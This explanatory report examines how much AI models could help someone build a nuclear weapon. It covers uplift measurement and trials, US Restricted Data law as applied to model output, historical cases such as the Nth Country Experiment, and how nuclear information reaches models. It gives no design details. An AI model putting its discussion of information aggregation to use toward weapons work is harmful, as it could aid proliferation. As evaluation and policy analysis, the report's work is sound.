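# AI and nuclear weapons knowledge: what is known about the help AI models can give

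## What a nuclear weapons effort needs and what uplift means

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can discuss almost any subject that people have written about, including nuclear physics, which has a large literature. Governments and AI developers want to know whether such a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The nine states that have nuclear weapons keep most of their designers' knowledge secret, and officials who test AI models against that knowledge publish little of what they find. The public evidence consists of some experiments, company documents, and a long record of who has tried to build a bomb and how they fared.

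Whether an AI model's answer helps someone trying to build a nuclear weapon depends on what that person lacks and how far they would have got without the model. Arguments about this tend to go wrong because people don't first say what would count as help. For example, one person shows that a chatbot will explain nuclear fission, and another replies that a school textbook explains it too.

### Material, knowledge and an organisation

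Any nuclear weapons effort needs fissile material (uranium or plutonium), knowledge, and an organisation able to engineer and build. The knowledge includes tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and which documents do not fully convey. The organisation needs people who can turn a design on paper into working equipment, and managers who allow them to do so.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that made the first atomic bombs, had cost about $1.9 billion in the money of the time by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 84% of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the fissile material, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. This was the first project of its kind, and a later one could divide its money differently. Cost is also not the same as difficulty, since inexpensive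 knowledge can still be indispensable.

A chatbot can directly supply knowledge, but not uranium. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies review that the US Congress requested, describes knowledge as a lesser barrier for a terrorist group than nuclear material.

How a weapons project is organised gets less attention than it deserves. In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Hymans (2012) counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had a bomb by the time he wrote, after about 17 years on average; six had failed, and Iran's case was still open. China succeeded while poor, and oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed, so money does not explain the difference. Libya bought everything on offer from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad,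 and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium, which Hymans blames on the way its rulers managed their scientists. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked a team leader how long one crucial machine would take. The team leader thought it would take two years but said one out of fear. He was given 45 days, and the machine broke on its first test run.

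The slowdown has other possible explanations, chiefly the export controls and inspections that came with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hymans answers that it began at least 20 years before those controls had much force. Seventeen projects are too few to settle the matter, and he concedes that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure. Still, Libya's experience counts against the view that having the right documents and equipment is enough. An AI model might have helped Libya's engineers understand the documents and equipment they had, but it is harder to see how one would have helped Iraqi scientists who were afraid to give their boss an honest completion date.

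### Who might be asking

A lone person typically has no material or organisation, and may know a little physics. A model can improve only their knowledge. Because they start with so little, their score on a written test could rise a lot while they got hardly any closer to building a weapon.

The National Academies committee notes that states hold almost all weapons, material and design expertise, so a terrorist group would need a state's complicity, a failure of a state's controls, or the failure of the state itself. The committee judges that any state assistance would substantially raise a group's chances of making a crude device that worked. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think that a modern weapon is probably beyond a non-state actor, but that a crude device made with information that is already public is possible. If they are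 right about the public information, a model would mainly help such a group save time and avoid mistakes.

A state without a weapons programme has a budget, universities, some industry and the authority to build large facilities, and it can in principle produce its own fissile material. Libya and Iraq both began in this position. Help for such a state would come as answers to many ordinary engineering problems over years. It might affect how soon the effort succeeds, or whether it fails, rather than whether the state can begin.

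A state that already has a nuclear weapons programme employs people who know its secrets. They would learn little about weapons from a model trained on public text, though it could still save them time on software, calculations and paperwork, as it does for other engineers.

The user's expertise matters for all of these types. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in biology, someone with partial expertise who is missing one piece of knowledge, one item of equipment or one step is more worrying than a novice. According to the post, research has still concentrated on novices because experts differ so much from one another that comparing two groups of them reveals little. The post suggests having each expert do matched tasks with and without the model, and comparing only that expert's own results.

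### How a language model learns, and why it makes fluent errors

A language model learns from text rather than from facts that programmers enter one by one. During training, a program feeds the model a passage in pieces, each a word or part of one, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next piece more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. A model predicts the next word in a chemistry textbook better if its parameters have absorbed some chemistry, so training it to predict text also gives it knowledge of the subject. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many models can also search the web or read documents that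 the user gives them.

Basic training rewards a model for producing probable text, which is not always true, so the model does not end up with a store of verified facts. Expert tone and grammar appear in an enormous number of sentences, while a particular fact may appear in only three, one of them wrong. A model can therefore learn to sound like an expert without learning the fact. Asked for the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century engineer, it may confidently give a year that is plausible but wrong. Developers have reduced this tendency but not eliminated it. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), called it foolhardy to rely on a language model for any safety-critical task, though he was describing much weaker systems than today's.

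Nuclear weapons are a poor subject for this kind of learning. Secrecy keeps the most reliable documents out of the public record. The National Academies committee found no lack of open information on crude devices, but warned that its accuracy can be suspect. A model trained on that record can repeat its errors as fluently as its accurate information. An experienced engineer may notice the errors, but a novice cannot, and could be set back by a confident wrong answer.

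A model cannot learn tacit knowledge directly if nobody wrote it down. But people do write about why a procedure failed and how they fixed it, and a model that has read thousands of these accounts may offer advice close to an experienced colleague's. Stewart left open whether models can hold and pass on tacit knowledge, and thought the question needed much more work.

### Uplift is a difference

Uplift is the usual word for a model's contribution. It means how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI model than they could using only the other resources available to them.

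Suppose a group of people answers 40% of a set of questions correctly with the internet, and 55% with the internet and a model. The uplift on those questions is 15 percentage points, which doesn't by itself show that the model would help anyone build a weapon. The 55% score alone doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out how the group would have done without the model. If an older model that anyone can download would have brought the same group to 52%, the new model adds three percentage points over the older one. Both 15 and three are correct, so anyone who reports one of them has to say what the comparison was.

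The baseline for measuring uplift also has to suit the actor. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the gain over publicly available research and tools. That baseline is reasonable for a lone person, who has little else, but it would overstate the uplift for a state that already has its own nuclear engineers.

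Taking a test once affects how a person does the second time, so researchers usually divide volunteers at random, give one group the model, and compare the groups' average results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials about what goes wrong. The two groups may not stay separate, because a volunteer told to use only the internet can easily open a chatbot. The developer may update the model halfway through. People who have never used AI may gain little from it today and much more after six months of practice. Real attackers do not volunteer, so students or professionals stand in for them. Since a study can examine only a few routes to a harmful result, finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. A trial therefore measures the effect of one model, at one time, on one population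 doing one task. In some trials, people have done worse with AI than without it.

### Four claims that people run together

"AI can help someone build a nuclear weapon" might mean any of four claims, each stronger than the last. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish the stronger ones.

1. *The model talks about the subject.* A transcript proves this. It shows that the model did not refuse, and tells us nothing about whether the answer was any good.

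2. *Its answers are correct.* This needs a marker who knows the right answers. For most school subjects that is easy. For nuclear weapons, many of the people who know are under a legal duty not to say, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, records experts' view that progress is difficult without deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. An outside physicist can check an answer against public science and no further.

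3. *They exceed what a search finds.* A marked answer sheet cannot show this, however high the mark. It takes a control group that has the same time and motivation and a search engine, as in the example of the 15 points. Time counts here too: if the model delivers in ten minutes what a competent searcher would need a week to assemble, that is uplift, even though every fact was already public.

4. *They change what someone can accomplish.* This needs evidence that an actor of a given type gets further on the task itself, and for that the actor must have been short of something the model provides. Biologists can at least test harmless laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory that did so, comparing people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet, in a field where skill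 is often a greater barrier than knowledge. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for a nuclear weapon from beginning to end. Researchers have to make do with partial substitutes, such as written plans that experts mark, together with what history suggests about where such efforts fail.

The trial that Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon tested separately whether a model gives technical instruction, whether that instruction is correct, and whether it improves people's plans. In the nuclear part, 97% of the plans that volunteers wrote with a model's help drew on at least one exchange that a keyword method counted as technical instruction. Experts rated the instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 26% of the plans, but this measures correctness only through the raters' overall impression. When experts marked all the plans without knowing which had involved the model, the gain over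 plans made with ordinary web search did not reach the level set in advance as material. To reach it, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the marking scale, both when volunteers wrote a plan from nothing and when they revised an old one, so a smaller real gain could have gone uncounted. The volunteers planned how to acquire and move nuclear material, not how to design a weapon, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

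## How the law restricts nuclear weapons information

A trial in which volunteers tried to design a weapon, rather than acquire and move nuclear material, would also have raised a legal problem. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons can be a government secret even if no official has ever seen it, and a private person who works it out alone can break the law by passing it on. Congress wrote that law decades before language models existed, and it is unsettled how the law applies to them.

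### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives special protection to Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition applies no matter who produced the data.

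Nuclear secrecy began with physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, who withheld results they feared Nazi Germany could use, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). The Manhattan Project then imposed strict controls, which Congress continued in the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' site. The 1954 Act let companies share some of the research so they could develop nuclear power.

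Most government secrets become secret only when an official decides under an executive order that the information needs protection and marks the document. Restricted Data needs no such decision, which is why lawyers call it "born secret" or "classified at birth". In a brief that James Goodale quoted in the New York Law Journal, the government explained that Congress wanted to stop sensitive information from getting out before officials could assess it.

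The Department applies the Act through a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which is less sweeping than the phrase "born secret" suggests. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the Department's Office of Classification decides whether to classify it. The director can classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director must weigh, among other things, whether the information would help a hostile state or terrorists develop a weapon, whether the public would benefit from it, and whether it is so widely known that classifying it would discredit the classification system. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it. Officials presume that basic science, civilian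 power reactors and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs are classified. Most of what a chatbot tells a physics student is therefore not Restricted Data.

Other secrets can become public with time, but Restricted Data stays classified until an authorised official declassifies it. Anyone may propose declassification, and the Department reviews its classification guides at least every five years. A leak does not declassify information, although a sufficiently credible one will prompt officials to consider declassifying it. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Energy to report newly discovered inadvertent releases to Congress in every even-numbered year.

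To hold Restricted Data, a person normally needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to have it. Under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, a person or company that wants Restricted Data for a business or profession can apply for a permit, but only for data applicable to civil uses of atomic energy.

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* explains that it is information, mainly about the military use of weapons, that the Departments of Energy and Defense have jointly moved out of the stricter Restricted Data category. The Department of Energy can also forbid people to spread unclassified controlled nuclear information, which includes security arrangements at nuclear defence facilities. PolicyRisk, a regulatory reference site, lists this category under a separate section of the Act and a separate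 rule.

Help can be illegal even when it involves no secrets. The Act forbids people to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad without the Secretary of Energy's authorisation, and Part 810 of the Department's regulations applies this rule to unclassified technology and technical assistance. Part 810 exempts public information, which would cover much of what a model has learned from public text. It is less clear whether the exemption covers new engineering advice that a model generates for a foreign user's plant.

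In Britain, section 79 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it an offence to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. The offence depends on the likely effect of the disclosure rather than on whether the information belongs to a category like Restricted Data.

The American classification rule may expire. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) attached an expiry date to many of the Department's regulations, including this one. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless the Department received significant objections. The rule would then lapse after five years unless the Secretary extended it. The Act and its definition of Restricted Data would remain.

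### United States v. Progressive

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* is the best-known attempt to use the Act against a private author. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, sent the Department an article about the hydrogen bomb by a freelance writer, Howard Morland, and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. Judge Warren (1979) wrote that two officials concluded that a significant portion of it was Restricted Data. The Department offered to help rewrite those passages so that the article could appear. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

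The government admitted that some of the information was public, but claimed the right to censor even public information if someone combined it in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country. The defendants replied that any diligent person could find what was in the article, that the country was not at war, and that the predicted harm was conjecture.

Warren suggested that the two sides put their dispute to a panel of weapons scientists, media representatives and a lawyer, and said he would issue an injunction if either refused. He issued it the same day, 26 March. The article contained concepts that he could not find in public sources. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of gifted scientists. But he thought it might give uplift to a medium-sized country, helping it move faster by sparing it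 some "blind alleys".

He then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but that a later court could correct the mistake. Wrongly allowing publication, however, might help to bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The argument is powerful, but a judge could use it to justify almost any restraint once the feared harm is large enough, however unlikely.

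The preliminary injunction would last only until a final decision, which the court never made. After other publications printed the information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. Christianson writes in *U.S. v. The Progressive* that the government preferred dropping the case to pursuing a massive and probably unpopular one against the press. He adds that neither Morland's article nor the others contained the details needed to design a weapon.

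The government dropped the case before trial, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to use the Act to silence someone who has used no secret documents. Warren was a trial judge, so his ruling does not bind other courts. He also did not have to decide whether a combination of wholly public facts can be Restricted Data, because he found that some of Morland's concepts were not public. Anyone who tried to enforce the Act in this way today would face the same constitutional obstacle. Mark and Scher explain that courts presume an order against publication is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

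### Whether a model's output can be Restricted Data

No court is known to have applied the Act to an AI model. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton University argue that it may well apply, and they ask the government to tell developers when it does. Their argument is a legal opinion, not an official position.

The Code of Federal Regulations allows the Department of Energy to classify information that private people generate without a government contract. A model's detailed answer about weapon design could therefore be classified even if the model was trained only on public text. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may make this decision, and they must make it in writing. The Department must then announce that it has made such a decision, though not what the decision was about.

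The law is unclear on whether a chatbot's answer is Restricted Data before an official signs a decision about it. If the general presumption about new information applies, the answer is Restricted Data as soon as it appears on the user's screen. If private information becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary or Deputy Secretary says so, the answer is not restricted until then, and those two officials could examine only a tiny fraction of what chatbots write in a day. Zhang and Henderson read the Act in the stricter way, so that even a student's independent discovery is secret from the start. The rule requiring a written decision is some evidence against their reading, though a rule cannot narrow the statute it implements.

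An answer that repeats a standard textbook is an easier case, because officials consider how widely known the information is. But information on the internet can still be classified. A model may repeat a leaked secret from its training data or a web search, and the company would probably have no way of knowing.

The law is harder to apply to answers that combine facts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials can classify a statement that combines two or more unclassified facts in a specific way. They can also classify a large collection of unclassified items if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. Facts can reveal more together than they do separately. For example, the times when a museum's guards change shift, the position of a side door and the date of a delivery may each be public, but a thief could use them together to work out when to come. Language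 models are good at collecting and arranging facts in this way, and they do it for anyone who asks.

Zhang and Henderson cite *Progressive* to argue that there is a "high chance" of liability when a model synthesises nuclear information from public sources. They say that Morland's facts were public and that his synthesis was new. The case does not support a conclusion that strong, because Judge Warren found that some of the concepts were not public. The compilation rule supports them better, but it governs how officials classify documents and does not establish that a developer has committed an offence.

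The Act's criminal offence of communicating Restricted Data requires either intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren inferred such a reason largely from the harm he expected, and that a prosecutor could quote AI companies' own warnings about nuclear risk. But officials had told the magazine's editors in person that the article contained Restricted Data, while a developer usually has no such notice about any particular answer. A general warning that models may become dangerous is weaker evidence of knowledge. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to violate the Act.

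The definition covers data "concerning" weapon design and doesn't require the data to be correct, so it could cover a model's wrong answers. Officials would have little reason to classify wrong answers, since they wouldn't help an adversary. But someone without access to the classified information can't tell whether a plausible answer is wrong.

The model itself might also be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if people can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, the parameters may be "born secret" along with the output. If a company keeps the parameters private and filters the answers, they think only the output might be born secret. The Code of Federal Regulations gives their suggestion some support, because it counts anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information as classified matter. The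 difference matters in practice because a company can still block answers from a model it keeps private, but it can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

Mark and Scher expect constitutional free speech protection to cover text that people produce with a model, but probably not the model's parameters. If they are right, the government could stop the release of a model more easily than it could stop someone from publishing that text. Courts have not settled either point.

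Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may leave nuclear information entirely to the federal government, which would prevent states from enforcing their own AI laws on that subject. They had in mind California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable if their models' output led to mass casualties. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide whether the Act overrode it.

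### What a developer without clearances can test and publish

The classification rule applies to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data. On a literal reading of the Code of Federal Regulations, a developer that asks its model for weapon designs and saves the answers must protect them as if they were classified until a trained reviewer has checked them. A company without clearances is unlikely to employ such a reviewer. It can send the answers to the Department of Energy, which has to review them before publication anyway, but *The Progressive* was taken to court after it sent the Department its article.

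The developer can't privately ask an expert either, because people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm whether something in the open literature is classified or accurate. A confirmation can do more damage than the original text. If weapons designers marked a model's answers and the developer published the mark for each question, readers would likewise learn which answers to trust. An overall score would reveal much less, although the Department might still want to review it.

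An uncleared developer can still do a fair amount. It can check whether a model refuses, test its knowledge of public science, or run trials on tasks that involve no weapon design, as Amazon did. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy Research* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT that stayed within similar limits. The tests covered an open-source program for reactor physics but avoided two export-controlled programs that do similar work, as well as other sensitive topics. The paper says ChatGPT would probably have done worse on the controlled programs, because less about them is public. Checking answers about weapon design requires people who already know the secrets, such as those at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

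## What outsiders have worked out without access to secrets

People wondered how much nuclear secrecy really prevented long before there were AI models. If capable outsiders could work out a weapon design from a library, a model trained on the same material would mainly save them time. A model would matter much more if it filled in something they couldn't work out themselves. Government scientists ran an experiment on this in the 1960s, and a university student made his own attempt at a design a decade later.

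### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts began to talk about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of other states would follow. Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, wanted to learn what such a state could do without access to secrets. In the spring of 1964, its managers asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design a weapon that would give a small country significant influence in foreign affairs. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

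The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, has published the surviving records with a commentary. The team had to avoid classified information and work from unclassified literature, though the laboratory gave them computer time and other unclassified technical help. They held security clearances because any design they produced would be Restricted Data from the start. Managers kept them apart from the other staff. The committee supervising them communicated only in writing, because a weapons designer's facial expression could have revealed that they were on the right track.

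The managers expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three years and about three person-years of work, partly because the team chose the harder of two approaches, which they found more interesting and thought had more potential. They said they could have finished the other one much sooner. Two reviewers at the time said the choice made sense for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results.

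Nobody built the weapon, but the laboratory gave the design a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The plans were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. A State Department official who announced a briefing on the project called the design workable.

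The experiment is good evidence that secrecy did not stop able physicists from producing a design that experts found credible, but it is weaker evidence about outsiders in general. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and he put the three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. They also had help that a real outsider would lack. When they proposed a test, weapons designers gave them the result, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, but everyone has known that since 1945.

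The Department of Energy released part of the summary report in 1995, after the National Security Archive requested it. Officials removed the list of publications the team had used, most of the design, the chronology and the main conclusions. Without the chronology, nobody outside the government can tell which parts of the work took longest. An appendix covers what the three knew about weapons beforehand and the "possible security leaks" they had noticed at the laboratory and in print, but officials removed those details too. Outsiders therefore can't check how strictly the team kept to open sources.

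### The Princeton undergraduate

John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium better. He argued that if a below-average student like him could design a workable bomb on paper, almost any intelligent person could. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise his paper but said he would give him no classified information. Phillips read declassified reports, did his own calculations, and telephoned companies under false pretences. He handed in the paper in May 1976. Dyson gave it an A and took it out of circulation.

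The newspapers called Phillips the A-Bomb Kid. The government never seized his paper, but someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI. Time magazine later exaggerated the story, writing that the government had to classify the paper and that Pakistani agents had tried to kidnap him. Lange remembers months of argument on campus about whether the bomb would have worked, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton alumni.

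Dyson thought it was pointless to argue about whether the device would explode, because the sketch was too rough to tell. He was frightened by how quickly and easily a twenty-year-old had collected the information. The case is therefore much stronger evidence about finding information than about designing a weapon. The Livermore team's design went much further than Phillips's, but it was also an untested prediction. Designers learn which assumptions were wrong when people make the parts, assemble them and test the result.

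*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, uses Livermore's early failures to show how little documents help people who have never built a weapon. The government founded the laboratory in 1952, and its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos, the older weapons laboratory, had written down. Their first two tests, a decade before the Nth Country Experiment, both failed, and one explosion was too weak to destroy the tower that held the device. Dennis adds, however, that the Livermore designers were trying to make weapons completely unlike those of Los Alamos, so their ambition may explain some of the failure.

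### The argument from tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists of technology MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) turn observations of this kind into a general argument about disarmament. They start from the premise that designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics. Tacit knowledge exists only in the people who have it, and they pass it on by working with their successors. If a generation of designers died without training another, that knowledge would be lost, however many documents they left. Anyone who then wanted a weapon would have to go through something like the original invention again. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude, with qualifications, that people could "uninvent" the bomb in this sense.

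The argument also applies today to people who have never worked in a weapons programme, because they are in much the same position as someone who finds the documents after the last designer has died.

Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the first bomb programme. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the argument, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

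The rest comes from interviews with dozens of weapons experts, including designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. By the 1990s the laboratories had put much of what they knew into computer simulations of weapons, some up to a million lines long, but the designers were emphatic that human judgement was still needed. Dennis reports that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such people even at the height of the Cold War. In 2005 Linton Brooks, then head of the NNSA, told reporters that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus", according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. Senior managers at both laboratories have said that confidence in the existing weapons ultimately depends on expert judgement, according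 to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*.

Frank, who had overseen the Nth Country Experiment, held a similar view. He told officials in briefings that many people after the war had believed in a secret that could be passed to another country on a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

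### States that had the documents

Several governments received far better information than any library holds. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet scientists, who were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but its copy also took longer than the original project and differed significantly from the American design.

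China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, if press reports are right. Dennis, who relied on public reports and had no access to classified material, thinks this did very little to speed up Pakistan's bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. Iraq was good at buying equipment, but its engineers needed time to learn to operate it.

Governments could also try to hire people who had the knowledge. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western officials feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would go to work for states that wanted the bomb. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that no mass exodus followed, and that states with successful programmes almost always staffed them with their own citizens and rarely recruited foreigners for important work. Many of these states sent their first generation of nuclear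 scientists abroad to train in peaceful laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Iran may be a partial exception, since it appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach some specialised skills, though this was also a way to learn from a person rather than a document.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but does not stop it. A programme without this knowledge fails more often at the beginning and costs more.

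### Objections to the argument

The time states took to build a bomb is, by itself, poor evidence about tacit knowledge, because design was only one of their problems. The Soviet Union had to create a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which could account for most of the four years it took. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the massive effort it took to produce the plutonium, but maintain that the documents still left design problems unsolved. We can't tell from the total time how much of the delay came from each. In Iraq, as Hymans argues, poor management may explain as much as missing skills do. Pakistan is the better case for MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, if the reports are true, because it received fissile material along with the blueprints.

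The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against this argument. Its participants had no experience of weapons, but within three years they had a design that a veteran thought would work. A defender of the argument can reply that they were talented and had expert help, and that tacit knowledge matters most in building a weapon, which they never did. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the argument, because tacit knowledge would then matter mostly for making a weapon and less for designing a simple one.

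MacKenzie and Spinardi concede something similar. They found nothing to rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly, and they think South Africa did this to some extent. The designers they interviewed worked on advanced weapons for a military that expected every one to be reliable. A group that would accept a large chance of failure might need much less judgement than those designers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Selden said that a terrorist group could certainly do it if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

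Weapons designers' claims about the value of their own experience are not neutral evidence, though they may well have been right. After the United States stopped testing weapons in 1992, designers who wanted to keep their laboratories open had a reason to say that nobody could replace their experience. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, accepts the general point that people can always dispute what tacit knowledge consists of and how much it matters, and that the sides they take tend to follow their interests.

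Skills that are tacit today may not stay that way. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. Early on, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into machines that laboratories can buy and train their staff to use. Some of the expertise that the first weapons programmes had to develop has also been built into equipment, so later states could buy what the Americans had to invent. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

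### What a model could add

An AI model could add little to what people like the Livermore team can achieve on paper. They produced a credible design without one, so a model would mostly save time on that step. That could still be useful, since three person-years is a lot of work for a small group, and a model can search, calculate and write programs. How useful depends on which tasks took up that time, and the government has removed that information. A state that must also produce its own fissile material may gain nothing from finishing a design earlier if it then has to wait for the material.

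The team worked for three years without anyone to tell them whether the design was right. A model trained on public text could not easily have told them either. It would have given them an opinion whenever they asked, but it would have had no better grounds for it than they did.

The Soviet Union and Pakistan apparently had more reliable written information than a model could learn from public sources, and both still needed years, which suggests a rough limit on the value of documents. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a blueprint, can answer follow-up questions. But Britain could question people who had worked on the bomb, and its work was still not quick. If models do turn out to help a state substantially, they may do so during the long period of trial and error, when engineers are trying to find out why something has failed. None of these cases shows how much an adviser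 who had only read about the work would have helped.

Neither the experiment nor the Phillips case shows what people without scientific training could do. Phillips is the closest example, but he was a physics student at a leading university with Dyson as his supervisor. A model can now do much of the information gathering that alarmed Dyson, even for someone who knows no physics. But that person would also need the model to do the calculations and judge the design, and could not check its work on either.

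## How nuclear information can reach an AI model

When an AI model answers a question about nuclear weapons, it may have learned the information in training, received it during the conversation, or inferred it from other information. A safeguard that closes one of these routes usually leaves the others open. For example, a user can still upload a document that the developer kept out of the training data.

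### Training on open literature

Developers collect text from the public web, books, journals and computer code, and train the model on it. The text on nuclear subjects includes physics textbooks, reactor engineering texts, histories of weapons programmes and declassified government reports. It can also include leaked or accidentally released secrets, as well as errors, because the programs that gather the text can't reliably detect either.

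A trained model usually paraphrases, mixing many sources. It may be able to recite some text word for word, mainly text that appeared many times in its training data, such as a famous speech. It is much less likely to reproduce in full a passage that appeared once among trillions of words, but it can. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critical report on the AI industry's involvement in nuclear power, cites research in which people recovered training data from image generators by studying their output. The report warns that nuclear data could leak in the same way.

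A Microsoft team spent six months training a model on American nuclear regulations and licensing documents to help write paperwork for power projects, according to ITPro's *Microsoft is using AI to get its nuclear projects approved*. Developers publish much less about the training data of their general-purpose chatbots. Outsiders mostly have to guess what the data included from the chatbots' answers, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the fact was in the training data or the model derived it.

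### Live web search

A model with web search sends a query to a search engine, and a program pastes text from the results into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from that text. This does not change the model's parameters, so it does not permanently learn the text.

Search lets a model use pages that appeared after its training, or that the developer had removed from its training data. It also gives the model a page's exact wording and figures, which the model may not be able to reproduce accurately from training alone. But a person could have found the same page, so the uplift comes from saving time, reading foreign languages and choosing between sources. If a website's owner deletes a page, search can no longer reach it unless someone has kept a copy, but the deletion doesn't affect a model that has already trained on the page.

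Anyone can confirm that this route exists, because companies advertise search as a feature. It is harder to show that a model will choose a reliable page over one written by a confident amateur.

### Inference from scattered facts

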